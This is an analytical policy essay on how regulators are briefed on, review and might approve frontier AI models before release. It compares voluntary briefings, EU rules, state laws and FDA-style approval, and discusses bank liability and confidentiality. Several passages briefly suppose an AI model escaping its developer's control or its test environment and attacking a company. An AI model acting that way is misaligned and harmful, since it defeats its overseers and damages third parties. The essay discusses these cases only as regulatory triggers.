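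On the public evidence, the delay was Anthropic's own decision. Johnson mentions no government briefing or request in his account of it. The timing raises suspicion because the NSA had reportedly been pressing Anthropic about cryptography for weeks. But Amodei's essay did not mention cryptography, as The Business Times noted, and working on better misuse filters fits a concern about customers using the model to hack. Anthropic may still have discussed the delay with officials without disclosing it. Amodei presented the decision as an example to competitors, and he wanted new legislation that could let CAISSI decide when a pause in training was justified.

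The six-week delay could still be useful to regulators, since it is longer than the 30 days in the June order. But by early December no public account showed that Anthropic had told any bank supervisor, utility regulator or infrastructure agency what the delayed model could do.

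## How a briefing differs from regulatory approval

Anthropic could set the length of its own delay because no American law required it to get anyone's consent before releasing a model. A company that makes artificial heart valves, by contrast, must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may not sell a valve until the agency approves it.

### Seven tests, taken from medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and premarket approval is the usual route for new devices in the riskiest class. The company submits scientific evidence, normally including clinical trials, to provide "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. The FDA can demand more data and inspect the factory. Its rules allow 180 days for the review, but that period can restart if the company has to supply major new information. If the agency refuses approval, it must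 give reasons, and the company can ask for a review or go to federal court. If the company sells the device anyway, officials can seize the stock and prosecutors can bring charges.

The table compares four arrangements using seven tests drawn from these features. The column on the June 2026 framework is based on the president's order, because the framework itself is secret.

| Test | Pre-release briefing | June 2026 framework | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | FDA premarket approval |
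|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to apply | No | No | Duty to notify, but not to ask permission | Yes |
| Stated standard | No | Classified threshold | Public, but general | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Evidence the authority can demand | None | None; the developer offers access | Documents and access to the model | Trial data and factory inspections |
| Decision with reasons | No | Whether a model is covered; no duty to give reasons | None needed for release | Yes |
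| Power to refuse | No | No | No routine veto; can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes |
| Appeal | Nothing to appeal | None in the order | EU courts | Agency review, then federal courts |
| Penalties | None | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Seizure, fines, prosecution |

A system counts as approval if companies must apply and the authority can refuse. Other tests, such as whether the standard is public and whether companies can appeal, mostly determine whether the system is fair. If officials could block a release under a secret standard, without giving reasons or allowing an appeal, companies would still need approval but would not know how to get it.

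### The clause ruling out mandatory licensing

Section 3(c) of the June order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as the legal basis for a permit system, but the clause does not stop them from using powers they have under other laws. Section 5 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, expressly preserves each agency's existing legal authority. Section 3(c) doesn't bind Congress either, and a president can replace it with another order.

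The administration may have had little choice but to make the scheme voluntary. In general, a president can tell agencies how to use their existing powers but needs Congress to give them new ones. The podcast Scaling Laws discussed the executive branch's lack of clear legal authority to vet models with the former White House adviser Dean Ball in a May episode, *Rapid Response* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme is weak because major developers may decline to take part. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine worried that officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions.

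The White House went further than the clause, writing on social media that it was not overseeing AI models because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (quoted in Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline less than two weeks later.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted foreign access to the model with a private "is-informed" letter, according to Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*. The bureau uses such a letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Schneider writes that the apparent triggers were a worry about a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse) and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

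This was much closer to approval than anything in the June order. A company that ignores such a letter risks heavy fines, and its staff can go to prison for wilful violations. The bureau can also refuse the licence. But it does not have to publish the letter or its reasons, and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court. The letter was not a premarket approval, because it came after release and concerned only foreigners, though Americans lost access to the model too.

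### What the EU requires, and when

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, which include all frontier models. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations at a steady pace over 100 days. It passes the 10²⁵ threshold on day 20, so it must notify the Commission by day 34, more than two months before training ends. The company surely planned the run in advance, so the duty would arise even earlier. This is probably the earliest notice that any law in force requires. However, the Commission learns from it only that a large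 model is coming, and little about whether the model can break into a bank's computer systems.

The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, sets the deadlines. Signatories send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market. In some cases they can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. If a model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, signatories report the incident within two days of finding out.

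These duties began to apply in August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. It had none of these powers when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, which helps to explain why it had to settle for a "high-level briefing".

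Even now, a developer that has notified the Commission doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing its model. The Act also applies only to models that developers put on the EU market. A company that gave a model only to American partners would arguably have no obligations to the Commission, although this would be harder to argue if a partner, such as Microsoft, had staff across Europe.

The Act does not require a developer to tell the European Central Bank or an energy regulator about a new model. The AI Office might pass on a warning, but the Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information, so the Office could not simply forward a developer's report to every bank supervisor in Europe.

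### State law in California, New York and Illinois

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report on a new model's risks no later than the day they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A summary could therefore describe an unreleased model. But the office responds to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires and does not supervise banks or utilities. The law does not require developers to send the summaries to the regulators that do.

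New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, comes closer to giving financial regulators advance warning. It puts the office that oversees frontier developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises state-chartered banks and insurers. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, so if an unreleased model escaped from its test environment and attacked a company, a financial regulator could learn of it before release. But a developer would have no incident to report if its model was very good at hacking and had not caused a safety incident.

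The Illinois AI laws in force at the start of 2026 covered uses such as hiring and therapy, and did not require developers to tell financial or infrastructure regulators about upcoming models. Illinois legislators considered bills on frontier models during the year, so this may have changed.

### When an informal step works like a permit

Bank supervisors have shown how a notice can turn into a permit without a new law. In November 2021, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told the banks it supervises that certain crypto activities, such as holding customers' crypto-assets for safekeeping, were legal. But before starting, a bank had to notify its supervisors in writing and wait for a written reply that they did not object. In 2023, the Federal Reserve set a similar condition for banks that wanted to deal in dollar-backed tokens.

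Another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), formally asked its banks only for notice and information, but it also sent more than twenty banks letters asking them to pause their plans or not expand them. Documents it released in 2024 and 2025 show that some banks answered several rounds of questions and then heard nothing for months. These banks had not been refused, so they had no decision to appeal. The three agencies withdrew these policies in March and April 2025.

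A non-objection is formally weaker than an approval, but banks still waited for the letter. Going ahead without it would have gained them little and annoyed the supervisors who examine them every year, rate their management and can hold up a merger.

AI developers have no examiners, so officials who ask them for something usually have less leverage. The request to stagger GPT-5.6's release is the hardest case. No public account identifies a law that required OpenAI to agree, or a standard for deciding which customers could have the model. Yet if Altman described the arrangement correctly, officials were approving customers one at a time, and a company they turned down would have had to wait as if it needed a permit.

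OpenAI also made significant changes to the model at the government's request before releasing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. OpenAI and Anthropic both objected that the government's moves were excessive for the safety problems officials had found. OpenAI may have complied to stay on good terms with the government, a customer, but it had also seen Anthropic's models go offline twelve days before Altman spoke to his staff. The arrangement looks like an informal permit for the preview stage. It doesn't amount to approval of the public release 15 days later, because nothing known shows that OpenAI needed anyone's permission to go ahead.

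The government can also apply pressure as a customer. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about how the military could use the models, not when Anthropic could release them. But it showed other developers that they might lose business if they quarrel with the government, since such a label can also drive away the many private firms that do defence work.

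If the Pentagon announced that it would buy only models that had gone through the 30-day review, that would be a purchasing rule rather than a form of regulatory approval, because a developer that skipped the review could still lawfully sell to everyone else. A developer might skip the review if government sales were 2% of its revenue, but at 40% it would take part and describe its participation as voluntary. That share may well rise after the June directive on giving defence and intelligence staff the most advanced models. No public account so far shows that officials have tied a contract to early access.

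### When a request becomes coercion

The Supreme Court considered official pressure on private companies in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the RAISE Act office. In 2018 she was investigating insurance policies endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA). According to the NRA, she told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing the company for other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups.

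The Court unanimously allowed the NRA's lawsuit to continue. It held that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to cut ties with it, but may not threaten to use their power in order to punish or suppress speech. Judges look at the whole context, including the official's tone and authority, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Although the official had a legal right to pursue the violations, she could not, if the NRA's account was true, offer leniency in exchange for help in silencing the NRA.

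Under this test, an official who tells OpenAI that a model worries her and asks it to release the model to a few partners first would be persuading. If she adds that Commerce could send OpenAI a letter like the one Anthropic got, she would probably be threatening. Nobody has published what officials said about GPT-5.6.

OpenAI would have trouble winning such a case even with a recording of the threat. *Vullo* protects speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code is protected, but people can read source code. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, and OpenAI sells access to a service instead of publishing them. Officials would also argue that they wanted to prevent hacking, not suppress opinions. The White House's remark about "chilling effects on free speech" would help the company,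 though a social media post is not a legal concession.

Somebody also has to sue, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill rarely wants to. A developer that does sue may not win damages. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo herself was immune from the NRA's claim for damages, because the law had not been clear enough at the time. Even a favorable ruling would do little for a developer in the middle of a launch if it came seven years later.

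### The proposals for compulsory review

Some of the pressure for formal review comes from the companies that would be reviewed. After the events of June, they had reason to prefer a known test with a deadline to a private letter on a Friday. Regulators would also gain, because a bank supervisor who is briefed learns only what the developer chooses to share. An approval authority could demand the test results and block release until the developer had warned the makers of vulnerable banking software.

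On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by brokerage firms, that writes rules for them and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA.

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes the next step, in which models would have to pass the test to enter the US market "once the assessment protocol is shown to be effective and robust". Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on the board. The rules would cover open and closed models from any country but exempt start-ups and academic work. The plan therefore starts as early access and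 ends as approval, and the important question is who decides that the test is good enough to become compulsory.

Within days, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped to develop a similar plan for a body under the SEC. Unnamed people said that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and that it was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and developers tired of inconsistent treatment. Bloomberg could not establish what the body would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. By early December there was no public sign that the administration had created such a body, although Hassabis had wanted one running before the end of the year.

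A private regulator also has a constitutional problem, because Congress can't simply hand government power to a private body. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper on this problem. In 2024 an appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A FINRA for AI that blocked a model would likely need similar government review, which would add time.

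Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that certifies aircraft. His company later shared a more cautious draft bill with Congress. Under that bill, only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The judge would have to find that the model could soon and predictably cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. In June, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that a jailbreak was that dangerous. This requirement protects the public from arbitrary decisions, and it would also have spared Anthropic two difficult weeks.

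The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on November 10, would go further by requiring developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its initial release, along with information about its training, tests and deployment plans. The review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In September, Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block certain models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Reuters based its report on unnamed sources, and the bill's text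 was not public.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which improves the chances of an AI law. But they will need either the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on the companies to check themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

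Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't break into other people's systems. An internal team checks whether these controls work, and an outside auditor checks again. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure the problems are fixed. There is no government-appointed auditor and no common test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

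By the seven tests, the accord is further from approval than the EU's rules. The companies have no legal duty, and no official makes a decision. An auditor who found in November that a model could forge bank payments would tell the board committee, but nothing in the accord as described would oblige the committee to tell a bank supervisor. The accord could still do some good, because a director who has read such a report will find it harder to approve a launch the next week. In the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), advocates of regulation call it an unacceptable risk to leave safety to the companies while their models become harder to understand.

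### The case against approval

Approval takes time, and a model that helps attackers also helps people repair software. If an agency had started a 180-day review of Mythos Preview on April 7 and withheld the model until the review ended, partners would have received it on October 4. By the British estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind, attackers might have had a similar model by then, and the partners would have lost six months of repair time.

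This is a good argument against copying the FDA's timetable, but a weak one against the current proposals, since the House bill allows 60 days at most. A law could also let selected defenders use a model during the review, so that only the public would have to wait.

Shorter deadlines make the shortage of government experts more serious. A small team might not finish in 30 days, and under the House bill the developer could then release the model anyway. The Commerce Department's testing centre is already short of money. The NSA has far more people who understand hacking, but its interest in secrecy makes it an awkward choice for deciding what to tell banks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that money is not the only problem, because expertise has moved into private companies and there is "no settled science" of measuring what a frontier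 model can do. Developers also keep changing their models, so a certificate issued in March may no longer describe the model in use in June.

An industry-funded body could hire those experts, at the risk of serving the industry. The same article compares this with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis. It proposes keeping developers' money away from whoever writes the safety standards, while letting developers pay for shared testing equipment. Capture could also happen less visibly, because large developers can wait a month for testing and pay for a department to manage it, so they may come to favor rules that a smaller competitor can't afford to follow. Hassabis's exemption for start-ups reduces this problem, but only for those that haven't built a frontier model.

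Of the objections to regulatory approval, foreign competition carries the most weight with the administration. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a cheaper rival to the leading American models. David Sacks called it "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval. In May he had argued against approval on the opposite ground, that American companies were already holding back dangerous models on their own.

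An approval law could stop an American company from offering a Chinese model that had not passed the test, but not a criminal abroad from downloading the weights and attacking an American bank. Reviewing American models would still be useful while those models are ahead, because it would give banks and software makers time to repair flaws before a downloadable model can find them too.

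## Records, secrecy and who is left out

The FDA has to give its reasons when it refuses to approve a heart valve, but Bessent and Powell published no account of what they told the bank chiefs in their April 7 warning. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argues in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, that the lack of a record could hurt the banks in court.

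No written record of the meeting is public. Shah writes that none was produced, but officials or bankers may have taken notes. Either way, a bank has no official summary to cite if somebody later asks what the warning required.

### What an unwritten warning could mean in court

If attackers broke into one of the five banks next spring through a flaw that a faster patch would have closed, investors and customers would want to know what its chief executive heard on April 7 and did afterward.

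The shareholders could sue the directors in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies. Under the 1996 *Caremark* decision, directors breach their duty if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they have a system but consciously ignore the warning signs that reach them. It is also settled law that shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

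Shah relies on *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case over a deadly listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream, to argue that a board cannot ignore a red flag. But the shareholders won that ruling because Blue Bell's board had no system for monitoring food safety, according to Thompson Coburn's *Why Mission Critical Risks Create Liability for Corporate Directors*. A large bank's board already receives regular reports on cybersecurity, so shareholders would have to prove that the directors knew of the warning and deliberately did nothing.

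The law professor Jennifer Arlen found that *Caremark* claims based only on weak cybersecurity have consistently failed, according to The Regulatory Review's *Corporate Director Liability in the Era of Cybersecurity Risks*. One reason is that Delaware courts have mostly used the doctrine against boards that let their companies break the law, whereas a hacked company is often a victim. Her work suggests that claims could succeed where directors also neglected the accuracy of the company's public statements about its security (The D&O Diary's *Cybersecurity and the Duty of Oversight*, 2025). Cleary Gottlieb's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Cyber Warfare* warns that boards could face real legal exposure if they fail to respond to red flags from employees, auditors or outside assessments.

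In one Delaware case against a bank's directors, a gap in the minutes counted against them. The board had hired a law firm to look into the bank's overdraft practices, but the minutes did not mention the firm's recommendations, and the bank took more than 18 months to change the practices. It later agreed to a $50 million penalty and $141 million in repayments to customers. The National Law Review reports that the court found the allegations of bad faith sufficient. But that board had received a report on specific practices at its own bank, while the bank chiefs, on the public evidence, got a general alert on April 7. No court has decided whether such an alert from a Treasury secretary is a red flag.

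Investors could bring a different claim, that the bank misled them. Since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to describe each year how they manage material cyber risks and how their boards oversee that work. Companies must also report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. These duties are settled, but the four-day rule did not apply because a warning is not an incident. Shah argues that the warning might have made a bank's description of its risks incomplete, and that its lawyers cannot judge this without knowing what the officials told the chief executive. Nobody has tested this argument. Investors could read Anthropic's claims on the day of the meeting and Bloomberg's report two days later, so they soon knew most of what the bankers knew, unless the officials had been more specific than the reports suggest.

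Shah's third doctrine fits banks badly. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a case about a hotel group that hackers had broken into three times, a federal appeals court confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat poor data security as an unfair business practice. The test weighs the cost of better security against the likely harm. For example, if a $2 million repair would prevent a break-in that would cost customers $100 million, and a company estimates the chance of a break-in at 1%, the expected loss is $1 million and the company might reasonably skip the repair. If a warning raises that estimate to 5%, the expected loss is $5 million and the company should pay for the repair. Shah infers that a warning from Bessent and Powell raised the standard of security that the banks must meet.

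But Shah does not mention that Section 5 of the FTC Act, the provision behind *Wyndham*, excludes banks. Bank regulators enforce the ban on unfair practices by banks, and customers cannot sue under Section 5. The reasoning could still matter in an ordinary negligence suit, where a court also asks what precautions were reasonable given what the bank knew. The reasoning would apply more directly to a software company that had received a similar briefing.

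A bank examiner can act on a warning without waiting for an attack or a lawsuit, but this may become harder. In October 2025 two bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, proposed narrowing the definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice. In a letter of June 3, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren told Bessent that examiners would have to show that a cyber weakness was "likely", not just possible, to do material harm to a bank's finances. Warren opposes the administration's bank deregulation in general, but this objection is strong, because a very large bank could ignore the April warning, suffer an expensive break-in and remain financially healthy.

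### Shah's four rules

Shah wants the Treasury, the Fed, the OCC, the FDIC and CISA to issue joint guidance with four rules:

- The guidance would set out when a meeting is warranted. There should be a credible assessment that a model is much better than earlier tools at finding or exploiting flaws, and evidence that someone has used this ability on software that supervised firms run. Ordinary supervisory channels should also be inadequate.
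- Chief executives would have to attend in person. The list would include systemically important banks and other financial firms, along with major energy and health care organisations.
- The agencies would send those who attended a confidential written summary within a set period.
- Each organisation would pass the summary to its board's risk committee, document its response and include the findings in its regular cyber risk assessment.

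Shah cites two sets of rules from 2021 as precedents. One requires a bank to tell its main federal regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that it has happened. According to Shah, this rule grew out of years of informal coordination over inconsistent reporting. The other is a series of pipeline directives that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began issuing after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel line to the East Coast. The first directive gave operators 12 hours to report an incident. The TSA later extended this to 24 hours, and it rewrote a more detailed second directive after operators complained that it was too rigid. Shah blames these revisions on emergency measures that lacked adequate procedures.

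The precedents support Shah's view that informal habits eventually need rules, but they do not show what those rules should contain. Both make companies report to the government, while Shah wants the government to write down what it tells companies. Both are also binding, whereas Shah prefers guidance because agencies can issue it without a public consultation. Guidance generally cannot create new legal duties. Even without a legal duty, a bank would probably send its chief executive, just as banks waited for letters of non-objection before dealing in crypto. A power company has less reason to comply, because none of the five agencies supervises it.

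Shah expects the agencies to object that opponents in a lawsuit can demand written records, and that these records become informal precedents that limit what supervisors can do later. He replies that the officials had already given up much of their freedom to act later by calling the meeting. Each bank's lawyers now have to work out what the warning required, and the agencies cannot correct the lawyers' mistakes.

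There is some evidence for this. Eight days after the meeting, Sullivan & Cromwell sent out advice that relied on press reports for the meeting's purpose. The firm recommended faster patching and tighter access controls, among other things, and acknowledged that none of its recommendations was new. Lawyers did give advice without an official summary, but the advice was so ordinary that a summary might not have changed it.

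Shah's reply is weaker on frankness. A Fed chair who knows that his words will go to several risk committees, and perhaps later to a court, may leave out the name of a supplier whose software worries him, even though that name could be the most useful thing he has to tell the banks. He could mention it aloud and keep it out of the summary, but then the record would be incomplete.

Shah relies on the bank examination privilege to keep the summary confidential. The privilege protects the opinions and advice that regulators give banks, but generally not plain facts, and a judge can override it for good cause. Because the privilege belongs to the regulator, a bank would normally need the regulator's permission to show the summary to a court, even to prove that it had followed the officials' advice. The privilege was designed for bank supervision, so it might not cover the same summary when the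 agencies sent it to a hospital.

A one-page summary with the date, the general risk and the recommended steps would avoid most of these problems. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center went further and published its own warning, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), on April 28. The bulletin separates immediate steps, such as changing default passwords, from work for the next 30 to 90 days. It gives the launch date as April 14 instead of April 7, an error anyone can check because the bulletin is public. People outside the room have no such way to check what Bessent and Powell told the bankers.

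### Small banks, hospitals and water utilities

Shah's rules would not have included a community bank or a rural hospital in the briefing, because his list covers only systemically important financial firms and major organisations in energy and health care. Convenience may partly explain the April guest list. According to Bloomberg, many of the chief executives had come to Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest banks. There are good reasons to start with those banks, but they have the most security staff and need a general warning least.

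Large banks passed on some information about what Mythos had found to smaller banks, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (May 12). The model had found hundreds or thousands of flaws of low or moderate severity and was good at combining them into serious ones. Some banks were patching in days what used to take weeks. This informal sharing helps when a small bank runs the same product, but much less when the flaw is in a large bank's own code.

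Access alone would not have solved the smaller banks' problem. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Anthropic's best generally available model, and even the specialists at CrowdStrike spent a weekend working out how to use it before they started looking for bugs. In June, ICBA (2026), a trade group for community banks, told Congress that it hoped for equitable access to federal AI security resources. In comments to the FSB, ICBA pointed out that a supplier may add AI to a product without giving the bank any choice of model. A few companies run the core software of most small American banks, so officials could help thousands of banks at once by inviting those companies to a briefing.

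The public accounts describe no comparable meeting outside finance. In the Financial Express' *Beyond banks; Mythos widens India Inc's cyber risk map*, Srikara Rao of the technology company R Systems said "the real exposure is in the sectors that weren't" in the room when officials briefed the bankers. His company sells technology services and may have a commercial interest in this view, but the British tests are consistent with it, since they showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

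Hospitals complained early about the partner list for Anthropic's Mythos. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*, Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida noted that health care appeared to be missing from the list. Hospitals rely heavily on software from suppliers and cannot easily take a patient-record system offline for an update. Anthropic also required partners to sign non-disclosure agreements at first, but later let them share their findings. Before that change, a partner may not have been free to warn hospitals about a flaw it found in a product they used.

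The health sector then began to organise for itself. In August the Coalition for Health AI (2026) announced a working group of nearly 100 members. Its first practical guides are due at the end of the year, more than six months after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.

Water utilities have the fewest staff relative to the danger they face. The United States has roughly 100,000 water districts, and a small one typically has one to three technical employees, according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). Utilities can't easily disconnect their equipment, because running it offline can require more staff. New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH's water suppliers* (2026) describes a treatment plant in Concord that would need more than twice its present staff to do so. In July, attackers hit water systems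 in at least 12 states. The government tentatively blamed Iran, and no public account links these attacks to a frontier model.

Utilities got a written public warning on August 19, when five federal agencies described AI-assisted attacks on Siemens controllers, the small computers that run pumps and other machines. John Watters of the security company iCounter called the advice good but said that a typical small utility has one IT person for everything from email to the treatment plant (SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*). An earlier briefing would not have reduced that person's workload. A programme that Texas and the National Cyber Director launched on August 31 may do more, because it offers utilities free assessments and help with repairs. CISA also scans organisations' internet-facing systems for flaws, but by Warren's account it lost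 almost a third of its staff in 2025.

### Trading on what officials and executives hear

Early knowledge of a model can be worth money. Shares in cybersecurity companies fell the day after Anthropic confirmed in March that it was testing Mythos, and an official who already knew about the model could have shorted them. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone did.

American securities law treats information as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh its probability against its size. News of a critical, unpatched flaw in a listed company's main product might qualify, but a general remark that AI makes hacking easier would not. The April 7 meeting is a doubtful case, because Anthropic announced the model that day. The only information still private was how worried the Treasury and the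 Fed were, which became public two days later, and any details that have never been disclosed. Information from a full briefing before the March leak would be much more likely to count as material.

Trading on material secrets is generally illegal only if the trader, or whoever passed on the information, breached a duty. In 2016 a security company found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and worked with an investment firm that bet against St. Jude's shares before publishing the findings. Many people thought this was unethical, but the researchers had found the flaws themselves and were not insiders at St. Jude.

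The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that members of Congress, their staff and executive-branch employees have a duty not to trade securities on material non-public information they get through their work. This duty covers the House committee staff whom Anthropic and OpenAI briefed in April. Ethics rules also forbid executive-branch employees from using such information for private gain, and the Fed bars its senior officials from buying individual shares.

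A bank's chief executive cannot trade the bank's shares on material secrets he learns at the Treasury, because he is an insider at the bank. Whether he can trade shares in a cybersecurity company is less clear. The bank's policy may forbid it, and in 2024 a jury found a drug-company employee liable for using news about his employer to bet on a similar company. Otherwise, much may depend on whether he agreed to keep the briefing confidential, and no public account of April 7 mentions such an agreement. The bank must also have policies to stop its brokerage staff from misusing secret information, so it has to get a useful warning to its security engineers without letting it reach the trading floor.

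Officials could remove much of the doubt by keeping a list of attendees and telling them at the start what is confidential and how long they should avoid trading on it. Companies take similar precautions before a merger.

### Keeping a briefing secret

Several legal protections can stop information shared in a briefing from reaching the public or a courtroom. Which one applies depends largely on who gave the information to whom.

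| Protection | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bank examination privilege | Regulators' opinions and advice to banks | A court can override it; doubtful outside banking |
| Exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act | Classified material, confidential business information and bank examination reports in federal files | Apply to public requests, not to a demand from Congress |
| Protected critical infrastructure information | Security details that companies voluntarily give to Homeland Security under a set procedure | Information given only to the Treasury does not qualify |
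| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Details of threats, flaws and defences | Was due to expire in September 2026; may not cover a general account of a model |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Whatever the parties agree | Can stop a partner from warning others |

None of these stops a hacker. On November 24 the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, disclosed that an intruder had got into some of its systems. Network Security Magazine's *U.S. Treasury's FinCEN Takes Some Systems Offline After Cyber Intrusion* reports that companies that file reports for banks had noticed failures since November 18, though the bureau has not confirmed that the intrusion caused them. FinCEN receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions and has not said whether the intruder saw or took any. It also did not say how the intrusion happened or how long it lasted, according to CyberScoop's *FinCEN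 investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*.

News of a breach affecting the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence came the same day. It exposed only unclassified information, according to IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026), and nobody has publicly linked the two incidents. There is no sign that the systems held anything about unreleased models. The FinCEN breach is still relevant because the Treasury also leads Gold Eagle, which handles reports of unpatched flaws. The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, told Congress the following week that his agency uses the Treasury's cybersecurity resources, according to FedScoop. Shared defences can be stronger than those a small agency could afford alone, but a weakness in them may expose several agencies.

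In 2025, after attackers had read OCC officials' email for more than a year, JPMorgan and BNY reportedly cut back the information they sent the agency electronically. A developer worried about a similar breach might give officials a vaguer briefing.

Companies leak too. In April, three people reportedly gained access to Mythos through a supplier's systems, according to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Anthropic revoked their access.

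### Relying on the developer's account

Officials who don't have the model must rely mostly on the company selling it. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain, Ireland and northern Europe, said in April that the company was setting "our own safeguards and our own limitations", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* (2026). Mike Krieger, another Anthropic executive, told Reuters that the price should be low enough to encourage use and high enough to help fund the business.

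A frightening description helped sell Mythos Preview to partners, but before a public release a developer has more reason to play down a model's danger, because alarmed officials may ask for a delay. Regulators should therefore be most wary of exaggeration when a model is being offered to partners, and of omissions when it is about to be released publicly.

Bank supervisors could check Anthropic's claims without using Mythos themselves. They can ask the banks they examine to show them what the model found, but they have no power to demand this from Anthropic. By May, a senior bank regulator, whom Reuters did not name, had said the model was as powerful as expected. The sources described hundreds or thousands of low- and moderate-severity flaws, which gave a more useful picture than Anthropic's early examples because these flaws were in systems that banks ran. Regulators of hospitals and water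 companies could not easily make the same check in April because Anthropic's published list of partners included no operator from either sector.
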